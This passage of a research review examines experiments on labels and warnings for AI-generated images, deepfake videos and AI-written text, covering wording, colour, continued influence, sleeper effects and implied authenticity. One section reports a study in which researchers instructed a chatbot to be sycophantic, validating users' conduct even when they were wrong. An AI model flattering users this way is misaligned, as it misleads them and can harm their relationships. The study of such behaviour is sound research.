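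The experiment cannot isolate the effect of threat because each design combined several features. Designs 1 and 9 differed in wording, colour, icon and position, and design 1 covered part of the picture. Several participants complained about labels that got in the way, but moving the labels might solve that problem without making them less alarming.

The gap between the red and neutral labels is also less certain than the published tests suggest. The analysis treated each rating as if it came from a different person, but someone who suspects AI everywhere will give all eight images high ratings. If the ratings were independent, the gap of 0.28 points between designs 1 and 9 would be about four times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is about 1.55 times as large and the gap is only 2.6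 standard errors. The researchers' test, which allows for all 45 possible pairs of designs, requires about 3.2 for significance. Gamage and colleagues plan to reanalyse the data with a method that accounts for repeated ratings.

One result favoured a red label, design 2. People who saw it agreed more strongly than people who saw design 6 that the label made them think before engaging (3.58 against 3.35 on a five-point scale). No other pair of designs differed detectably on that question. This test also treated repeated ratings as independent, but the result suggests that a label can be worse at explaining where an image came from and still be better at making people pause.

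### Blunter wording in the same small banner

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of mixed designs by changing only the label's wording. Its two experiments included 7,579 Americans. Each saw one post containing an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. The label, if there was one, appeared in a small banner below the image. After some unrelated questions, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim, for example that Donald Trump had confronted police officers during an arrest in New York.

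The first experiment, in October 2023, had 3,223 participants and four labels. The second, two months later, had 4,356 participants and five labels. The table shows how four of the labels changed belief compared with no label.

| Label | What the label told viewers | Change in belief (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" (first experiment) | AI generated the media | −0.14 SD (−0.24 to −0.03) |
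| "Manipulated" (first experiment) | Someone altered, manipulated or fabricated the media | −0.27 SD (−0.37 to −0.16) |
| "False" (first experiment) | Independent fact-checkers reviewed the media | −0.23 SD (−0.33 to −0.12) |
| Combined label (second experiment) | AI generated the image, and it could mislead people | −0.34 SD (−0.44 to −0.24) |

None of the labels in either experiment raised belief. "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.13 SD more than "AI-Generated" did (interval 0.02 to 0.24), so the blunter word probably worked better. "False" reduced it by 0.09 SD more than "AI-Generated" did, but that difference could be due to chance.

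These results are evidence against the idea that viewers reject harsh wording, but they provide less evidence about alarming designs. The blunter labels were harm-based, but the banner's design was not threatening. It was easy to overlook, and some participants said they had not noticed it at first.

The second experiment gave less support to blunter wording. Its labels could state that AI had generated the image, that someone had edited or digitally altered it, or neither, each with or without a warning that the image could mislead people. The published averages imply that the AI statement alone reduced belief by about 0.23 SD and the warning alone by about 0.21 SD. The warning may have had no advantage over the AI statement because "could mislead people" is milder than "manipulated".

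Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a similar tie in Germany. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts that looked like Instagram's own, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, which was "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

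"AI-generated" lowered these ratings by 0.27 SD and "Misleading" lowered them by 0.28 SD. If the two labels were equally effective, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 95% of the time. The "Misleading" label also included small print disclosing that the post contained AI-generated media, so the comparison measures the effect of adding a harm warning to an AI disclosure. The warning added almost nothing here, but in the second American experiment it reduced belief by about a further 0.11 SD.

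Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat any label as a general reason for caution and pay little attention to its exact meaning. They also warn that stronger words such as "False" or "Manipulated" might provoke a political backlash, but they did not test those words. Only 27 of their participants identified with the political right, so their sample was also poorly suited to detecting a backlash in that group.

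People who had seen labels also rated unlabelled images as more authentic, by 0.057 SD (interval 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth of the labels' direct effect. This is evidence of implied authenticity, but the analysis pooled the two labels, so it cannot show whether blunter wording makes the problem worse.

### Why two warnings did less than the sum of their effects

If the two statements in the combined American label had worked independently, the label would have reduced belief by 0.44 SD (0.23 + 0.21). It actually reduced belief by 0.34 SD, a shortfall of 0.10. The confidence interval for the shortfall runs from −0.04 to 0.25, so there may have been none. The evidence for a shortfall is stronger in how credible people found the image itself (0.19 SD, confidence interval 0.05 to 0.33).

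Resistance is one possible cause. Viewers might accept one warning but feel pushed by two and discount both. The combined label still reduced belief more than any other label in the experiment, so resistance could have weakened its effect but did not cancel the benefit of the second statement.

A limit on how far belief can fall would produce the same shortfall without any resistance. Suppose 60 out of 100 viewers believe a fabricated picture of a bridge collapse, and either label alone would convince a third of them that it is fake. Each label alone then reduces the number of believers by 20. If both appear, the first convinces 20 people and the second still convinces a third of the remaining 40, or about 13, so the total reduction is about 33 instead of 40.

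The shortfall grows if the labels tend to convince the same people, which seems likely here. In the second experiment, participants rated the "AI-generated" label 0.21 SD more helpful than the "Misleading" label for judging whether content was true. Many viewers had apparently concluded from the AI statement that the post was false, so the warning added little. Some of the claims were also implausible to begin with, such as one that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. Viewers who already rated such a claim at the bottom of the scale could not rate it any lower.

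A limit on how far belief could fall and an overlap between the messages therefore explain the shortfall better than resistance does, although nobody measured resistance directly. Researchers could test for a limit by checking whether the shortfall is largest for posts that few people believed in the first place, and for resistance by checking whether it is largest among viewers who felt pressured by the second statement.

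### Sharing, liking and scrolling past

Someone who resents a label might share the post anyway to restore their freedom. Wittenberg and colleagues asked people how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post, or to look for more information about it. The "AI-Generated" label had no detectable effect on any of these. In the first experiment, it changed the intention to share by −0.04 SD (interval −0.15 to 0.08).

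The labels that didn't mention AI had more effect than those that did. In the first experiment, "Manipulated", "False" and a fourth label, "Artificial", all reduced people's intentions to share the post, like it and look for more information. The effects in the second experiment were smaller, and many were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even so, the labels as a group reduced sharing intentions in both experiments, by 0.15 SD and 0.11 SD, whereas defiance should have increased them.

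The fall in information-seeking is harder to interpret. Viewers have less reason to investigate a post once they accept that it is false, but they would benefit from checking if they had wrongly dismissed a true one. These experiments used only misleading images, so they can't show how often a blunt label would discourage a useful check.

In the experiment by Gamage and colleagues, labels made no detectable difference to liking, commenting or sharing overall. Two of the red designs reduced liking, from 1.67 on a five-point scale without a label to 1.51 with design 1 and 1.56 with design 3. With ten designs and several outcomes, a few such results could easily arise by chance. Few people wanted to engage with the posts even without a label, so the ratings had little room to fall. None of the red labels detectably increased liking, commenting or sharing, although the ratings could have risen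 a lot.

Viewers can also respond to a label by avoiding similar content. In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared a definite label with an uncertain one in two experiments in China, with 371 and 389 participants. Each person watched three short videos with no label, with "Content generated by AI" or with "Suspected AI, please verify". Participants then rated several statements, including one about intending to avoid similar videos. The table gives the average ratings from the first experiment, on a seven-point scale.

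| Label | Intention to avoid the content |
|---|---|
| None | 3.37 |
| "Content generated by AI" | 3.67 |
| "Suspected AI, please verify" | 4.05 |

In the first experiment, the uncertain label increased avoidance by 0.57 SD compared with no label and by 0.32 SD compared with the definite label. In the second, the increases were 0.88 and 0.85 SD. The definite label didn't detectably increase avoidance in either experiment.

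People who saw the uncertain label also reported more discomfort and confusion, and those who felt more of either were more inclined to avoid the videos. Gong and colleagues interpret this as cognitive dissonance between a realistic video and a label that casts doubt on it. But "please verify" also gives viewers extra work without explaining how to do it, so some may have preferred to move on. In fear-appeal terms, the label raises a problem but does little to increase viewers' sense of efficacy.

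Neither of these labels was threatening, but the result suggests another reason why a threatening label might fail. Some participants in the experiment with ten designs were unsure what "deepfake" meant, so even a label that sounds as definite as "Danger: deepfake" could drive people away through confusion alone. That might do harm if they scrolled past an accurate report, though not if the post showed a fabricated bridge collapse.

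### Colour tested separately from wording

In *Combating deepfakes*, Zheng, Gui and Ou (2026) assigned 317 social media users in China to deepfake videos with labels that varied separately in colour (red or white) and in how concretely they were worded. More concrete wording reduced people's engagement with the videos and increased their intention to verify them.

Colour made a difference only in combination with the wording. Zheng and colleagues found that concrete wording went with a stronger intention to verify when the label was red, but they found no such effect with white labels. If red had provoked much resistance, it should have weakened the effect of concrete wording, not strengthened it. The result is closer to findings on fear appeals, where alarm works best when the message also gives people something they can use. However, concrete wording is not the same as advice, and people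 who intend to check a video may not do so.

### Chatbot warnings of rising severity

The most systematic experiment on warning severity tested warnings about a chatbot rather than a fabricated picture. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system. The researchers instructed the system to be sycophantic, treating whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Earlier research had found that such conversations make people less willing to repair a conflict.

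One group saw no label. The other three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation:

- The mildest banner said "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The second also identified the chatbot as AI and warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The most severe banner repeated the second and added that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

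Each warning after the first added to the one before it, and all of them appeared in the same position. The table shows their effects relative to no label, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | AI disclosure | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No detectable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective the chatbot seemed | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
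| Likelihood of using it again | No detectable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one had been in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The two stronger warnings made people think less of the chatbot but did not detectably change their views of their own conflict. Apparently, people accepted what the warnings said about the chatbot, but the chatbot still influenced them. Reactance would instead be expected to make people argue with the warning or defend the chatbot.

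The more severe warning, about harm, produced no clear improvement over the warning about agreement, and no clear backlash. It gave people no advice, such as to ask a friend for another view, so the theory of fear appeals would predict little benefit from it.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap between people's opinion of the chatbot and its influence on them. The chatbot may have influenced people by making them feel understood, and the warnings did not reduce that feeling. People may also have thought that the warning applied to others, or that knowing about the flaw protected them from it. A fabricated picture could similarly influence viewers if it leaves them angry at a politician even after they accept that it is fake.

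The data only partly support the claim that the warnings did not reduce the chatbot's influence. The researchers had decided in advance to count a result as evidence of no meaningful effect only if its confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 SD or more. Of the four results on influence for the two stronger warnings, only the most severe warning's effect on the intention to repair the conflict met that standard. The intervals for participants' belief that they had been in the right include improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20 SD, which would be as large as the effects on trust.

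### How small a difference each experiment could detect

When researchers report that two labels did not differ, the experiment may have been too small to find the difference. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference, measured in standard deviations, and n gives the experiment an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. The figure 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². A difference must reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, and the extra 0.84 raises the chance of reaching that threshold from 50% to 80%. The 2 accounts for chance error in both groups' averages.

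Rearranging the formula gives d = √(15.7/n), the smallest difference that an experiment with n people per group can reliably detect. With 83 people per group, for example, it is about 0.43 SD. The table lists this difference for the experiments, assuming equal group sizes and one rating per person.

| Experiment | People per group | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gamage and colleagues | 83 | 0.43 SD |
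| Gong and colleagues, first experiment | 124 | 0.36 SD |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 292 | 0.23 SD |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | 645 | 0.16 SD |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 700 (planned) | 0.15 SD |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, second experiment | 726 | 0.15 SD |

Experiments that collect several ratings from each person can use fewer people. Averaging a person's ratings cancels out some of the chance variation, but not that person's general tendency to rate high or low. If each person gives k ratings, and any two of them correlate at r, the required number of people is multiplied by (1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

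For the ten designs, with eight ratings per person and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is (1 + 7 × 0.2)/8, or 0.30. This lowers the smallest detectable difference from 0.43 to about 0.24 SD, or to about 0.33 SD if the correlation is 0.5. Both are larger than the 0.22 SD gap between designs 1 and 9, so the experiment was not well suited to ranking its labels, although it could detect that the better ones worked.

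The German experiment used three labelled images per person. With a correlation of 0.2, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 SD between its two labels. It would probably have missed the 0.11 SD that the harm warning seems to have added in the United States, so the two results don't conflict.

Interactions are harder to detect because they compare two differences and so include the chance error of four groups. They require twice as many people per group, or 31.4/d². The second American experiment had 726 people per group, enough to reliably detect a shortfall of about 0.21 SD in the combined label, twice the observed shortfall. If Zheng and colleagues divided their 317 participants equally among four labels, they could reliably detect only an interaction of about 0.63 SD or more. Significant interactions in small experiments tend to be overestimates, so the advantage of combining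 red with concrete wording needs a larger test.

None of these experiments could reliably detect a difference of 0.1 SD between two labels, which would take about 1,570 people per group. Even a difference that small might matter on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

### The missing measure of reactance

These experiments mostly measured belief, trust, engagement or discomfort. The papers don't report testing whether a more threatening label made people feel angrier or less free to judge for themselves, and they don't describe any label with an alarming picture like those on cigarette packets. A limited search also found no experiment that used a reactance scale to test a graphic AI label.

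*Fight Fire with Fire?* (Chen and Mirhoseini, 2025) describes a plan for a related experiment that would vary the modality of deepfake warnings and the type of argument they use, and measure how people perceive and engage with the deepfake and the brand it targets. The planned minimum of 300 participants, divided among ten groups, would give about 30 people per group. With one rating each, that is enough to detect a difference of 0.72 SD, but almost all effects in the experiments on AI labels are smaller.

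The closest evidence still comes from Cozac and colleagues' test of a red stop sign. Reactance did not explain the sign's effect, but they tested it on climate posts and did not compare it with a plain caption.

Testing whether a red "Danger: deepfake" sign provokes more reactance than a grey "AI-generated" caption would take fairly few participants. If the difference were about 0.5 SD, the average in the cigarette experiments, the formula gives 15.7/0.25, or 63 people per group. Testing whether the red sign reduced belief by 0.1 SD less than the grey caption would take about 25 times as many. A small experiment could therefore easily show that people resent a threatening label, but it would have almost no chance of showing whether the resentment makes the label less effective.

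## Discounting of the warning, of true content and of unlabelled content

A label can fail even if no viewer resents it. A viewer may never notice the red sign on the bridge picture, or may believe it and still feel uneasy about the bridge. The sign may also work on that picture but make viewers doubt accurate posts or trust fakes that carry no label. Some of these failures happen because viewers follow labels too readily, which is close to the opposite of reactance.

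### Missing or doubting the label

If a label lowers belief by ten points among people who read it, but half of all viewers overlook it, average belief falls by only five points. This problem often doesn't show up in laboratory experiments. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, for example, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) showed people a warning on its own for at least five seconds before a video began. They note that real labels are often subtle and so may work less well than warnings in experiments.

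Viewers who do read a label may think it is wrong. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* reports an experiment with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU, in which one group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image and on nothing else. Yet 67% of the group said they had the impression that some AI images lacked a label, and 49% that some human-made images wrongly carried one. The questions were leading because they suggested that there might be errors. Still, people who cannot reliably recognise AI images will sometimes think a correct label is mistaken, without resenting it.

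### Believing the warning and still using the fake

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people can disregard a deepfake confession when judging guilt. They made their own deepfakes so that no participant could have seen them before.

The first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, used a secretly filmed video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some participants first saw a warning, headed "WARNING", that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), where 0 meant it was impossible to say.

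In the first experiment, guilt ratings averaged 0.87 among people who received the warning and −0.40 in the control group, a gap of 0.96 SD. The second experiment added a genuine video of an actor making the same confession. It also added a generic warning to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos", which did not mention the video participants were about to watch.

| Warning | Average guilt after the deepfake | Average guilt after the genuine video |
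|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Generic | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group averaged −0.29, so the deepfake raised perceived guilt by 2.43 points among participants who received no warning. The specific warning removed 1.52 of those points, or about 63%, leaving more than a third of the deepfake's effect.

The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a less serious deepfake, in which a fictional vegan influencer seemed to confess that somebody had seen her eating meat. The specific warning reduced the share of people who judged her guilty because of the deepfake from 87.5% to 56%.

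These averages include people who rejected the warning, but many who accepted it also relied on the video. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 participants who received the warning said the video was a deepfake, of whom 28 (54%) still used its content to conclude that Carter was guilty. The share was 45% in the second experiment and 50% in the third. Psychologists call it continued influence when information still affects people's judgement after they learn that it is false or unreliable.

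The result has two weaknesses. People who answered only "maybe yes" were counted as believing the video was fake, but someone who is 60% sure it is fake still has a little reason to suspect Carter. The whole case was also invented, so participants may have treated the confession as part of the story, just as filmgoers still consider a murderer guilty when they know the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky cannot rule this out, although nothing in the participants' written explanations suggested it.

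Spearing and colleagues found the same pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that "the content is likely to be false" lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but not to the level of a control group that had only read about the accident. In the second experiment, some participants also heard in a voiceover that the witness was a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The voiceover didn't make the warning more effective, and together they removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. The large samples make chance an unlikely explanation, but these cases were fictional too, and "likely to be false" means the accusation could still be true.

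One explanation for continued influence is that people dislike gaps in their mental account of an event. If the witness is fake, nobody knows who was driving, and even a discredited accusation fills that gap. On this account, the bridge picture should be fairly easy to dismiss, because the alternative, that the bridge is still standing, leaves no gap. A deepfake that blames a particular engineer for a real collapse should be harder to dismiss, because rejecting it leaves the cause unexplained.

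Fakes can also influence viewers through their feelings. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. In the American deepfake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who stormed the US Capitol. Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but still thought less of the politicians after watching them, especially politicians they had previously supported. A fact-check shown straight afterwards made the videos even less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Similarly, the warnings about a sycophantic chatbot made people think less of it, but it still influenced them.

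A message can also keep almost all of its influence when nearly everybody believes its label. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) asked 1,601 Americans to read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The arguments raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

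Of the participants told that AI had written the argument, 94.6% believed that it had. The AI label nevertheless changed the argument's persuasive effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of that effect.

This result differs in kind from the one for the fake confession. An argument for a policy can be sound whoever wrote it, so readers who believed the label had no strong reason to change their minds. A confession loses its value as evidence once people know it never happened. Calling the model an expert may also have reassured readers. Gallegos and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that people can believe a process-based label yet treat it as irrelevant, but much weaker evidence about labels on pictures that people take as records of events.

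### When the label fades before the picture

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues compared American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with soldiers who had not. The two groups' opinions differed more nine weeks after the film than five days after it, and the psychologists called this delayed increase in persuasion the sleeper effect. Later research mostly studied messages that came with a discounting cue, a reason to disbelieve them, such as an untrustworthy source. A label on a fake is also a discounting cue.

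Hovland's team first thought that people forget the cue and remember the message. But people in their experiments could often still recall the untrustworthy source when their opinions shifted, so the team proposed that people remember the cue but stop connecting it with the message. Decades later, other psychologists argued that the message and cue act like two opposing messages, and that the cue's effect decays faster when it follows the message.

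If a label's effect fades faster than the picture's, the label may offset the picture at first but not later. Suppose the bridge picture alone raises belief in the collapse by 20 points and the label lowers it by 20, so the label appears completely successful on the first day. If a month later the picture's effect has shrunk to 12 points and the label's to 4, belief is 8 points higher than if the viewer had seen neither.

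*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) is a meta-analysis of the experiments. Persuasion grew more over time when the message and the cue were both strong at the start, when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the cue came after the message. Immediately after reading, people who received a cue were still slightly persuaded in the message's direction, so the cues did not cause a boomerang effect.

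In one of the pooled experiments, students read an argument against a four-day working week, along with a cue that gave them reason to doubt it. When the cue came last, the argument had no effect at first, but agreement later rose by 0.23 SD for a short version and 0.30 SD for a long one. When the cue came first, the researchers detected no rise. Most of the pooled experiments were small, with an average of 27 people receiving a cue, so many could easily have missed a modest sleeper effect.

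The order of cue and message matters for AI labels because a warning screen comes before the picture, a caption appears with it and a fact-check usually comes later. *The continued influence effect and situation models* suggests why the effect of an early cue should last longer. People who know from the start that a source is unreliable take that into account as they form their understanding of the event. People who learn it later store it separately, and its link with the event fades.

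Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, tested warnings shown before, with and after news headlines. Their main analysis covered 418 Americans who rated 12 true headlines and three invented ones. Some had to click through a screen labelling the next story false, some saw that warning in a box under the headline, and the rest saw it on the next page. The screen lowered belief at first, though not clearly more than the box did. Two weeks later everyone rated the false headlines again without warnings, and people in all three groups again believed stories they had earlier known were false. Belief recovered most for stories that suited their politics, and the screen had only a small advantage.

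Every participant received some kind of warning, so the experiment cannot show whether warnings reduced belief after two weeks. But the design resembles a common problem on social media, where a fake can lose its label when someone screenshots and reposts it.

Other evidence suggests that labelled fakes don't usually become more persuasive over time. In the Hameleers experiments, the damage to politicians' reputations had mostly faded within a week. Repetition normally makes a statement seem truer, but *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found that explicit cues that a statement was false reversed this on average, so repeated statements seemed less true than new ones. The sleeper effect also depends on people thinking about the message, and few people think hard about a post as they scroll past. The effect is therefore a plausible risk for memorable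 fakes, but it doesn't give us reason to expect most labels to fail later.

### Doubting accurate content

A process-based label can appear on an accurate post, such as a true news story with an AI-generated illustration. Viewers who take "AI-generated" to mean "probably untrue" will discount something they should believe.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reported early evidence from two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling headlines "False". Participants were sceptical because they assumed that AI had written the whole text without human supervision, which is a belief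 about the text's reliability and not a reaction to a threat to their freedom.

Both experiments could have attracted unusual participants, as online experiments often do. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) avoided this in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* by drawing 3,861 adults from a panel recruited at random from British addresses. Participants read an article about a universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an icon and the words "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

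The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about four points on a scale from 0 to 100. It also reduced interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for it or on general concern about online misinformation. Like the readers in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, these participants thought about the author, but this did not affect their view of the policy.

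Wang and colleagues expected the label to do more harm among people who had first read a short explanation of how AI can produce news articles, but it did less, possibly because readers find AI authorship less alarming once they understand it. If so, the label may do less harm now than it did in the mid-2024 survey, when about half the participants asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

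*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labelling AI-generated images made them seem less authentic, as it should, but also lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

In an experiment published in the Journal of Science Communication, an AI label had a boomerang effect, making false posts more credible and correct ones less credible than they were without a label. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* reports that 433 people rated eight AI-written posts about subjects such as food safety and heart health, in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. Some posts carried a notice above the text that began with "Attention" and told readers that software had detected AI-generated content.

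The researchers suggest that readers took machine authorship as a sign of objectivity. That could explain why they rated false posts higher, but it doesn't explain why they trusted correct posts less. Another possibility is that the notice made readers less sure of their own judgement. If they would otherwise have rated correct posts above the middle of the scale and false ones below it, uncertainty would have moved both ratings towards the middle. Reactance doesn't easily explain the result, because readers who resented the notice should have defended correct posts as well as false ones. Labels lowered belief in false items in several of the larger experiments, so this result needs replication before anyone treats it as typical.

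Viewers may also follow labels that are wrong. In *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, Horne and Nevo (2025) ran three experiments with 1,313 people, who relied on warning labels to decide which news to trust even when the labels were mistaken. Horne and Nevo argue that people sensibly learned to rely on warning labels when humans applied most of them and were usually right, but that this habit will mislead people more often if error-prone automatic systems take over.

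Reactance would have protected these people, since anyone who resented a mistaken label and ignored it would have judged the news more accurately. The genuine video of John Carter shows the harm in trusting a label too much. When it was falsely labelled as a deepfake, the share of people who judged Carter guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. Officials who had taken bribes would benefit from such a mistake. They could get much the same benefit, which researchers call the liar's dividend, by calling the video fake themselves.

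### Trusting or doubting what has no label

Labels on some posts can make unlabelled posts seem more genuine (implied authenticity), or they can remind viewers that fakes exist and make them suspicious of everything.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that when only some of the AI-generated images carried labels, the unlabelled content seemed more authentic, an effect called implied authenticity. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a small effect of the same kind among German Instagram users.

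The effect can extend to fakes that involve no AI. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* combined true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images, and each participant judged six posts of each kind. Participants correctly rejected 85% of false claims with AI images when the images were labelled and 82% when they were not. But those who saw labels believed fewer of the true claims with AI images and more of the false claims with ordinary photographs. An old photograph of another bridge with a false caption would be an example of the latter. Belief in true claims with ordinary photographs did not change detectably.

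To measure the overall result, the researchers used a statistic called sensitivity, written d′, which reflects how well people tell true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims that a person believes, and F is the share of false claims they believe. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. d′ is 0 for someone who believes true and false claims equally often.

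Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A person of typical caution in this experiment would believe about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and about 40% and 25% with them. The loss is tiny and the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.046), but the labels clearly did not bring the improvement their supporters hope for. Even so, 76% of the participants who saw them wanted them on real platforms.

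General warnings about deepfakes can spread suspicion. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow ran two experiments in 2020, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). Some participants saw a political video below a message that began with "WARNING" and said that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes and that computers could now manipulate videos convincingly. They then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake.

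In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched either a genuine video of an actor playing a politician or a deepfake version of it. The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the genuine video by 0.73, and the two increases did not differ detectably. The warning therefore made people more suspicious without helping them recognise the fake.

The second experiment used real footage from 2002 of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect abortion rights. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the promise could have surprised them. The warning increased the share who thought the video was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also made more people doubt his record, lowering the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points.

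Ternovski and colleagues call their message general because it never stated that the video was fake. But it appeared directly above a single video, where viewers could easily have read it as a label. The results may reflect trust in a mistaken label as much as general suspicion. Deepfakes were rare in politics in 2020, and a reminder that they exist may have less effect now that people see them regularly.

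The generic warning about John Carter lowered his perceived guilt by 0.60 SD among people who watched the genuine video, but it did not detectably make them think the video was fake. They seem to have given less weight to video evidence in general.

Suspicion and implied authenticity can also cancel out. In a follow-up experiment on political images, *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall change in how people judged unlabelled AI images after seeing labelled ones. The paper attributes this to two opposing effects: labels made unlabelled images seem more authentic, but also made viewers more sceptical. Estimates of such separate effects usually depend on correlations between people's answers, so the near-zero total is more certain than the explanation. If the explanation is right, some viewers could have become too trusting and others too suspicious, even though the average barely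 changed.

### What an alarming label might change

None of these experiments compared an alarming label with a calm one that made the same claim. The table gives the most likely effect of making a label more alarming and the evidence for it.

| Problem | Likely effect of a more alarming label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers overlook the label | Fewer do | Indirect, from cigarette warnings |
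| The fake influences viewers who believe the label | Little change | Indirect, from chatbot warnings |
| The label's effect fades before the picture's | Unclear | Untested |
| Viewers doubt accurate posts with labels | More do | Indirect, from harsher claims |
| Viewers trust unlabelled posts more | Possibly more do | Untested |
| Viewers doubt unlabelled posts | Possibly more do | Untested against a calm warning |

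Pictures on cigarette packets attract more attention than text, so viewers who miss a grey caption would probably notice a red sign with a symbol. A more alarming label is less likely to stop a fake from influencing people who have already seen the warning. The warnings about John Carter were already blunt, and the chatbot warning that mentioned harm worked no better than the milder one. If people rely on a fake because rejecting it leaves a gap in their understanding, they need to know what really happened. "This bridge is open" might therefore reduce the fake's influence more than "Danger: deepfake", though these experiments did not test that.

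Smokers remembered more of the warnings when the packets carried pictures. If people remember an alarming label for as long as they remember the fake picture it marks, the label would prevent a sleeper effect. But it might also make the fake picture more memorable.

The greatest danger is probably to accurate posts. Altay and Gilardi found that "False" had three times the effect of "AI-generated", so viewers clearly respond to a label's meaning. An alarming design could make them read a process-based label as a claim that the post is false. Frightened viewers who feel unable to tell what is real may also practise fear control by distrusting everything. A red sign sharpens the contrast with unlabelled posts, which could increase their implied authenticity, but it also reminds viewers more strongly that fakes exist.

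### One hundred posts

Suppose a viewer scrolls past 100 posts, 30 fake and 70 accurate. The platform labels ten of the fakes, close to the one-third rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes. It also labels ten of the accurate posts, because they have AI-generated illustrations. With a plain label, the viewer believes 40% of the labelled fakes and 60% of the labelled accurate posts. The viewer believes 50% of the unlabelled fakes and 70% of the unlabelled accurate posts.

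The platform now switches to a stronger label, which halves belief in every post that carries it. In the last two columns, belief in unlabelled posts also changes by five percentage points, either rising (implied authenticity) or falling (general suspicion). All the figures are invented.

| Posts believed | Plain label | Stronger label | Stronger label and implied authenticity | Stronger label and general suspicion |
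|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fakes (10) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unlabelled fakes (20) | 10 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Labelled accurate posts (10) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unlabelled accurate posts (60) | 42 | 42 | 45 | 39 |
| All fakes (30) | 14 | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| Correct judgements out of 100 | 64 | 63 | 65 | 61 |

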